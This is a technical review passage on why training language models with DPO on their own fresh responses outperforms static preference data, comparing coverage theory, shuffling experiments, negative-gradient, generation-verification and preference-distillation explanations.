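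This procedure has no fixed ratio of own to external responses. If all seven responses to a preference prompt were equally good, 48% of the pairs would contain one own and one external response, 48% two own responses, and 5% two external ones. In practice the pairs depend on the jury's scores, so the model's own responses are preferred more often where it is already strong. This is close to the approach implied by the two-stage hypothesis, but the mix varies by prompt instead of being set for the whole model. Either source can supply the chosen response, which avoids the design that failed for He and colleagues.

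Liquid AI breaks ties in favour of the model's own responses to limit distribution shift. To reduce the shift further, it includes chosen responses from the static preference data in the earlier supervised training, where they make up 5% to 8% of the examples. For prompts that test instruction-following, the developers also revise the chosen response after the jury has picked it. The loss divides each log-ratio by the length of the response so that long answers don't dominate, and the final model merges the weights of several training runs. Because all these changes were made together, the models' scores don't isolate the mixture's contribution.

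## Whether coverage explains the advantage of fresh data

Training on a model's own recent responses usually beats training on a static dataset, even when a reward model fitted to that same dataset supplies every label. This is puzzling because sampling from the model adds no human judgments, and the reward model can't contain more information about preferences than its training labels did. Fresh responses may help by filling gaps in the static dataset's coverage. The advantage could also come from how contrastive losses behave on old responses, or from the reward model itself.

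### How coverage can improve during training

The worst-case bound described earlier assumes fixed coverage, because every pair comes from the starting policy. Kim and colleagues study the case where the policy generating the responses changes. A round of on-policy DPO moves the policy closer to the target, which is the best policy for the KL-penalised objective. The updated policy generates more of the responses that the target would, so the next batch of labels is more informative. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

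Let $r_k$ be the distance between the policy's parameters and the target's at the start of a round, and let $C(r)$ be the worst feature coverage of the target by any policy within distance $r$. With $n$ new labelled pairs per round, their analysis gives roughly

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{a\,C(r_k)}{n},$$

where $a$ collects factors that barely change between rounds. Suppose $C(r) = e^{2r}$, the largest value their general bound allows. The policy starts at a distance of 5, and the batches are just large enough for the first round to bring it to 2.

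| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 22,026 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 55 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.015 |

If all the pairs came from the starting policy, the coefficient would stay at 22,026, and reaching a distance of 0.015 would take about 18,000 batches instead of three.

To get within $\varepsilon$ of the target, offline DPO needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case, where $C$ is the coefficient at the start. On-policy DPO needs about

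$$\max\Big\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big\},$$

where $R$ limits the size of the parameters. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $R = 1$, and ignoring constants, the coverage terms are 10,000$C$ offline and 4.6$C$ on-policy. The other term, $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, reflects noise in the labels and remains however good coverage becomes. With $R = 10$ and $C = 10^8$, the formulas give $10^{12}$ pairs offline and about $7\times10^8$ on-policy. With the same $R$ and $C = 100$, both give about a million, so the theory promises a large saving only when coverage starts out very poor.

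The proof assumes a linear softmax policy, which multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(\theta^\top\phi)$ for a fixed list of features $\phi$ and then rescales. The target policy must belong to this class, and labels must follow the true Bradley–Terry probabilities. A biased judge would lead the policy to the judge's preferences instead. Each batch also needs at least about $C$ pairs, because the first batch still comes from the starting policy. The result therefore doesn't solve the problem of excellent responses that the policy almost never samples.

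*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives guarantees for policies that use their current estimates directly, without an exploration bonus, though its offline analysis still relies on a coverage coefficient.

In principle, well-chosen static data could provide much of the benefit of fresh data. Kim and colleagues also design a sampler that draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution whose responses cover every direction of feature space. This sampler needs only two rounds, and the number of pairs required no longer depends on $C$. A developer can compute the fixed distribution before training, but has to know the features and solve a design problem for every prompt, so the result is theoretical rather than a practical method for language models.

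Their experiments are consistent with the theory but do not test it closely. On the TL;DR task, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model kept improving over five rounds of on-policy DPO, while a copy trained for five passes over the first round's pairs stopped improving early and then got worse. But the on-policy model trained on five sets of labelled pairs and the copy on only one, so their training data differed in amount as well as coverage. In a second test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates of 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after successive on-policy rounds, compared with 41.3% after three offline passes. A fixed reward model labelled the fresh pairs in both tests, and neither test measured feature coverage during training.

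### The same data in a different order

Tang and colleagues tried to test coverage directly. They used four datasets: the OpenAI summaries, Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and Chat Arena, in which people compare two chatbots' answers. In place of human judgment, they used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to relabel each dataset and evaluate the trained policies, most of which had 770 million parameters.

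The offline policy trained on the relabelled pairs. A 770-million-parameter preference model, trained on the same pairs, labelled the online policy's responses. Both policies used the IPO loss, which pulls the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed value.

The study compares win rates at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, because a policy that has moved further has had more opportunity both to improve and to overoptimise. The offline results have an advantage, since they pool runs with many learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths, while the online results use a single setting. The online policies still generally won more often at a given divergence, and their peak win rate was higher on all four datasets, though by a smaller margin on Chat Arena and harmlessness.

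To test whether coverage explains the advantage of fresh data, Tang and colleagues saved all the data from an online run, which trained on batches of 32 labelled pairs for about 4,000 steps. Training offline on this data in its original order repeats the online run exactly, apart from hardware noise. They then shuffled the data and trained new policies on it. These policies saw the same prompts, responses and labels as the online policy, but did little better than policies trained on the original static pairs. They concluded that coverage alone can't explain the gap between online and offline training. Light shuffling did no harm, which is consistent with the finding that semi-online training often works nearly as well as fully online training.

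According to the data-quality hypothesis, offline training suffers because weak models generated the static responses. In a test of this hypothesis, the finished online policy generated both responses in every pair, and the 11-billion-parameter model labelled them. Policies trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model, although a much better policy had generated the responses.

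The loss depends only on the margins between preferred and rejected responses, so training can correctly rank responses the policy rarely generates without making the good ones more common.

Another experiment varied which models generated the two responses in each pair. Pairing responses from the starting model with those from an online policy at step 800 gave better results than pairing responses from the step-800 policy with those from step 4,000. Both datasets contrast a weaker model with a stronger one, but only the first includes responses that the policy might produce when training begins. Tang and colleagues suggest that such data allow at least one solid step of improvement, like the early stage of an online run. The original static pairs were also hard to beat, and they too were close to the output of the starting model, which had been fine-tuned on both responses in every pair.

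Several of their results favour coverage after all:

- On Chat Arena, the shuffled stream came close to online performance.
- With a "Best-of-2" loss, which simply imitates the winning response, the shuffled stream matched online training.
- When the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the shortfall from shuffling shrank on two of the three tasks tested.

The Best-of-2 result suggests that order matters mainly for contrastive losses, which, unlike imitation, can fall without making the winning response more likely.

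### Whether the test and the theorems concern the same coverage

Shuffling keeps the same data but no longer matches each batch to the policy being trained on it. In a shuffled batch of 32, only about three pairs come from any given tenth of the online run. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that coverage across the whole dataset explains the advantage of fresh data, but coverage of what the policy generates at each point in training may still matter.

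This result also doesn't contradict Song and colleagues, whose negative theorem for DPO concerns global coverage. The saved stream contains what the online policy wrote, which may not include the responses to which an offline policy mistakenly shifts probability. If an online policy starts to shift probability to those responses, it will soon sample them and have them scored.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates the theorem and attributes the advantage of online methods to exploration, which can find high-reward regions that the data miss. This differs somewhat from Song and colleagues' argument, which relies on the policy staying near the covered responses rather than exploring beyond them.

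The experiment is harder to explain by improved coverage alone. The pooled stream includes the late batches, which the policy generated when it was supposedly closest to its target. In a linear softmax model, a learner that fully minimised the loss on the pool would keep the information in those batches whatever their order, so the theory does not explain why shuffling does so much damage. Real networks take small steps and change their features as they train, so order can matter for reasons the theory leaves out.

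### Pushing down the model's own bad responses

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, separate two components of online reinforcement learning, sampling from the current policy and using a negative gradient, an update that explicitly lowers the probability of bad responses. DPO on static pairs has the negative gradient but no fresh samples, while repeatedly imitating the policy's best samples uses fresh responses without a negative gradient.

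Suppose a policy makes a particular mistake in 30% of its responses, but only 1% of the responses in a static dataset contain it. About 42% of random fresh pairs then include one response with the mistake and one without it, compared with 2% of static pairs. Online DPO therefore trains the policy against the mistake about 21 times as often.

They tested this with artificial preferences about length, so that they knew the true reward:

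| Test | What the labels prefer | Effect of fresher samples | DPO against imitating winners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Min Length | Shorter responses | Clear gain | DPO better |
| Skew Length | Shorter responses, with mostly short ones in the data | Clear gain | DPO better |
| Mode Length | Responses near the average length of 203 | Almost none | About equal |

Fresh samples and negative gradients both helped when the best responses were unlikely under the reference policy, but made little difference when those responses were already likely. On-policy DPO, which combines the two, gave the best results in the first two tests.

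They argue that both ingredients make training mode-seeking, meaning that it concentrates probability on some of the good responses. Imitation is mode-covering because its objective is to raise the probability of every good response in the data, so it moves probability more slowly.

This is partly an argument about coverage, since the frequent mistake in the example has a density ratio of 30. Tajwar and colleagues also say that on-policy sampling provides coverage of the response space. But one of their experiments, a toy problem with ten-token responses, removes gaps in the preference data by giving the learner the exact reward instead of a reward model's estimate. Stale samples still slowed learning considerably when the best responses were unlikely at the start, and mildly when they were common.

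The algorithm in that experiment trained the policy to imitate its best samples, so a negative gradient can't explain why fresh samples helped there. The results mostly concern how fast a policy improves within a fixed number of updates. They don't show that a policy trained on older samples would remain worse with unlimited training.

### Judging may be easier than writing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, begin with a theorem that makes the advantage of fresh responses look impossible. Suppose that reward models and policies can express exactly the same reward functions, and that training finds the exact optimum. Reinforcement learning on a learned reward and DPO then have the same solutions, whatever the coverage of the data. (With a reference policy, the proof also requires the model to be able to represent the best unrestricted policies.)

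This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues, whose guarantee requires bounded reward scores. Here, the reward model can overrate gibberish just as the policy can.

In practice, fresh responses still helped. The experiments used TL;DR summaries and kept the DPO loss, starting checkpoint and training settings the same. For each prompt, the policy wrote 25 summaries, and a reward model trained on the original pairs selected the best and worst. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge:

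| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on static pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on the supervised model's summaries | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Static DPO, then DPO on that model's summaries | 59.3% | 59.4% |

A second pass over the static pairs raised the smaller model only to 52.2%, so extra training alone doesn't explain its final 59.3%. The paper calls the last two methods online, but each generates its summaries once before a round of DPO, so both are offline as defined earlier. Choosing the best and worst of 25 also creates sharper contrasts than the original pairs had, so the new pairs differ from the old ones in more than the source of their responses.

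Swamy and colleagues then tested possible causes. They generated labelled summaries for nearly three times as many prompts, which hardly helped. This is evidence against the idea that redundant samples make optimisation easier. They also collected a narrower dataset in which the supervised model wrote every response. A further round of training on the policy's own summaries still improved the DPO model, so the gain didn't depend on a reward model learning from a wide mix of sources.

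They give two reasons to doubt the coverage explanation. HyPO's added KL penalty doesn't close the whole gap, and their own offline and online runs used the same regularisation. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because DPO applies its regularisation only through the responses in the data. Changing those responses changes coverage even if the loss stays the same.

Their preferred explanation is a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging an answer is simpler than producing one. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a modest dataset may be enough to learn a good reward but too small to learn the best policy directly. Reinforcement learning then only has to find a policy that is optimal for a simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies, including those whose implied rewards are very complicated.

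One piece of evidence is that a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model selected among a 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries about as well as a reward model of the policy's own size. The hypothesis also predicts that fresh responses stop helping once the gap disappears. Swamy and colleagues tried to remove it in two ways:

- They limited summaries to two words, which makes writing nearly as simple as judging. After offline DPO, a round on the policy's own responses raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%.
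- They replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written summary that the model can't see. Judging then requires knowing that hidden summary. The score went from 0.354 to 0.352.

Both predictions were correct, but they also follow from other explanations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are only 2.5 billion two-token strings, so two-word summaries are also far easier to cover than full-length ones. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model without access to the reference summary may give inaccurate scores, and fresh responses with inaccurate labels shouldn't help under any of these explanations.

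The hypothesis predicts that the gap vanishes with unlimited preference data. Coverage theory also predicts that the gap eventually closes, provided the static source can produce the relevant responses. Within the available data, the original version of the paper found that the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points as the dataset shrank.

### An explicit preference model without fresh responses

If the main benefit comes from learning an explicit reward, developers might get it without generating new data. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested this with a method called DP3O. It trains an explicit preference model on the static pairs, uses it to estimate how likely each chosen response is to be preferred, and then trains the policy on the same pairs with those estimates.

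For each pair, the policy's target probability is $\alpha + (1-\alpha)\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the estimate and $\alpha$ is the weight of the original label. If $\hat p = 0.7$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the target is 0.85. The loss is then lowest at a finite margin, as in reward distillation, and in this example that margin is 1.73.

The controlled tests used Anthropic's helpful and harmless prompts and a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters. A Mistral-based reward model served as the ground truth for labels and evaluation. In iterative DPO, an explicit reward model from the same checkpoint labelled the policy's own responses over three rounds.

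| Method | Wins against starting model | Wins against chosen responses | Gain in true reward | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 1.22 | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 82.7% | 53.2% | 1.39 | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | 84.3% | 61.1% | 1.71 | 2.67 hours |

DP3O took 42% less time than iterative DPO but 68% more than ordinary DPO. The paper describes DP3O's performance as comparable to that of iterative DPO. Their win rates against the starting model fit that description, but DP3O's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses was about eight points lower. DP3O closed half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO when the two win rates are averaged, and about a third when performance is measured by true reward.

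Replacing the explicit teacher with an implicit one also made DP3O worse, which fits the earlier evidence that explicit rewards often generalise better to new wordings. When Zhang and colleagues randomly flipped the labels, the implicit model could memorise them all, while the explicit model stayed at chance. This supports the idea that policies search a larger space of reward functions, although soft targets also help by reducing label noise.

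Accurate labels mattered more than fresh responses when the original data were noisy. With 30% of the labels flipped, DP3O's average win rate was 59.6%, against 54.4% for iterative DPO and 49.1% for DPO. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO's win rate fell to 11.3%, below DPO's 37.6%. Its explicit model had become unreliable, and each round of training treated that model's choices as certain.

### Which explanations are compatible

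Two of these experiments are especially useful for comparison, because each changes one part of online training. DP3O adds an explicit model's labels without changing the responses, while the shuffled stream keeps the online responses and labels but changes their order. If each explanation were the only cause, the results should look like this:

| Sole cause of the advantage | New labels on old responses | Online data in random order |
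| --- | --- | --- |
| The static dataset lacks the right responses | No gain | As good as online |
| Fresh pairs push down the policy's current mistakes | No gain | Worse than online |
| An explicit reward is easier to learn | Full gain | As good as online |
| Observed | A third to a half of the gain | Worse with IPO, about equal with Best-of-2 |

No row of the table matches both observations, but the explanations can work together. An explicit model can provide better labels, and sampling from the current policy means those labels can be applied to the mistakes the policy is making now. The generation-verification gap and DP3O support nearly the same account of the labels. Coverage improvement and the negative gradient both concern the responses, and imply that fresh samples should matter most when good responses are rare at the start.

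Results on harder tasks don't clearly show which explanation is right either. Swamy and colleagues expect fresh data to have a larger advantage on long tasks that require planning, but longer responses are also harder for a static dataset to cover. Li and Khashabi found that a model's own responses helped more in mathematics than in creative writing. A generation-verification gap could explain this, since mathematical answers are often easier to check than to find, but so could a difference in the quality of the static responses.

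A more decisive experiment would vary the source of the responses and the source of the labels independently. The responses would come from the static dataset, a shuffled online stream or the current policy. The labels would come from a ground-truth model, an explicit reward model or DPO's implicit reward, with both learned rewards trained on the same static pairs. All nine runs would use the same loss, reference policy and number of pairs, and researchers would compare them at equal KL divergence. If fresh responses kept their full advantage in the runs with ground-truth labels, better labels from an explicit model could not be the cause.

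Another training run could show whether fresh data works better because of its feature coverage or because it makes the policy's own mistakes less likely. In this run, a different model would paraphrase both responses in every fresh pair before training. The paraphrases would keep most of the content that determines preference, so feature coverage should change little, but the policy would rarely write those exact words. If the paraphrases worked as well as the originals, feature coverage would be the better explanation. If most of the advantage disappeared, the policy would seem to need corrections to the responses it actually writes.
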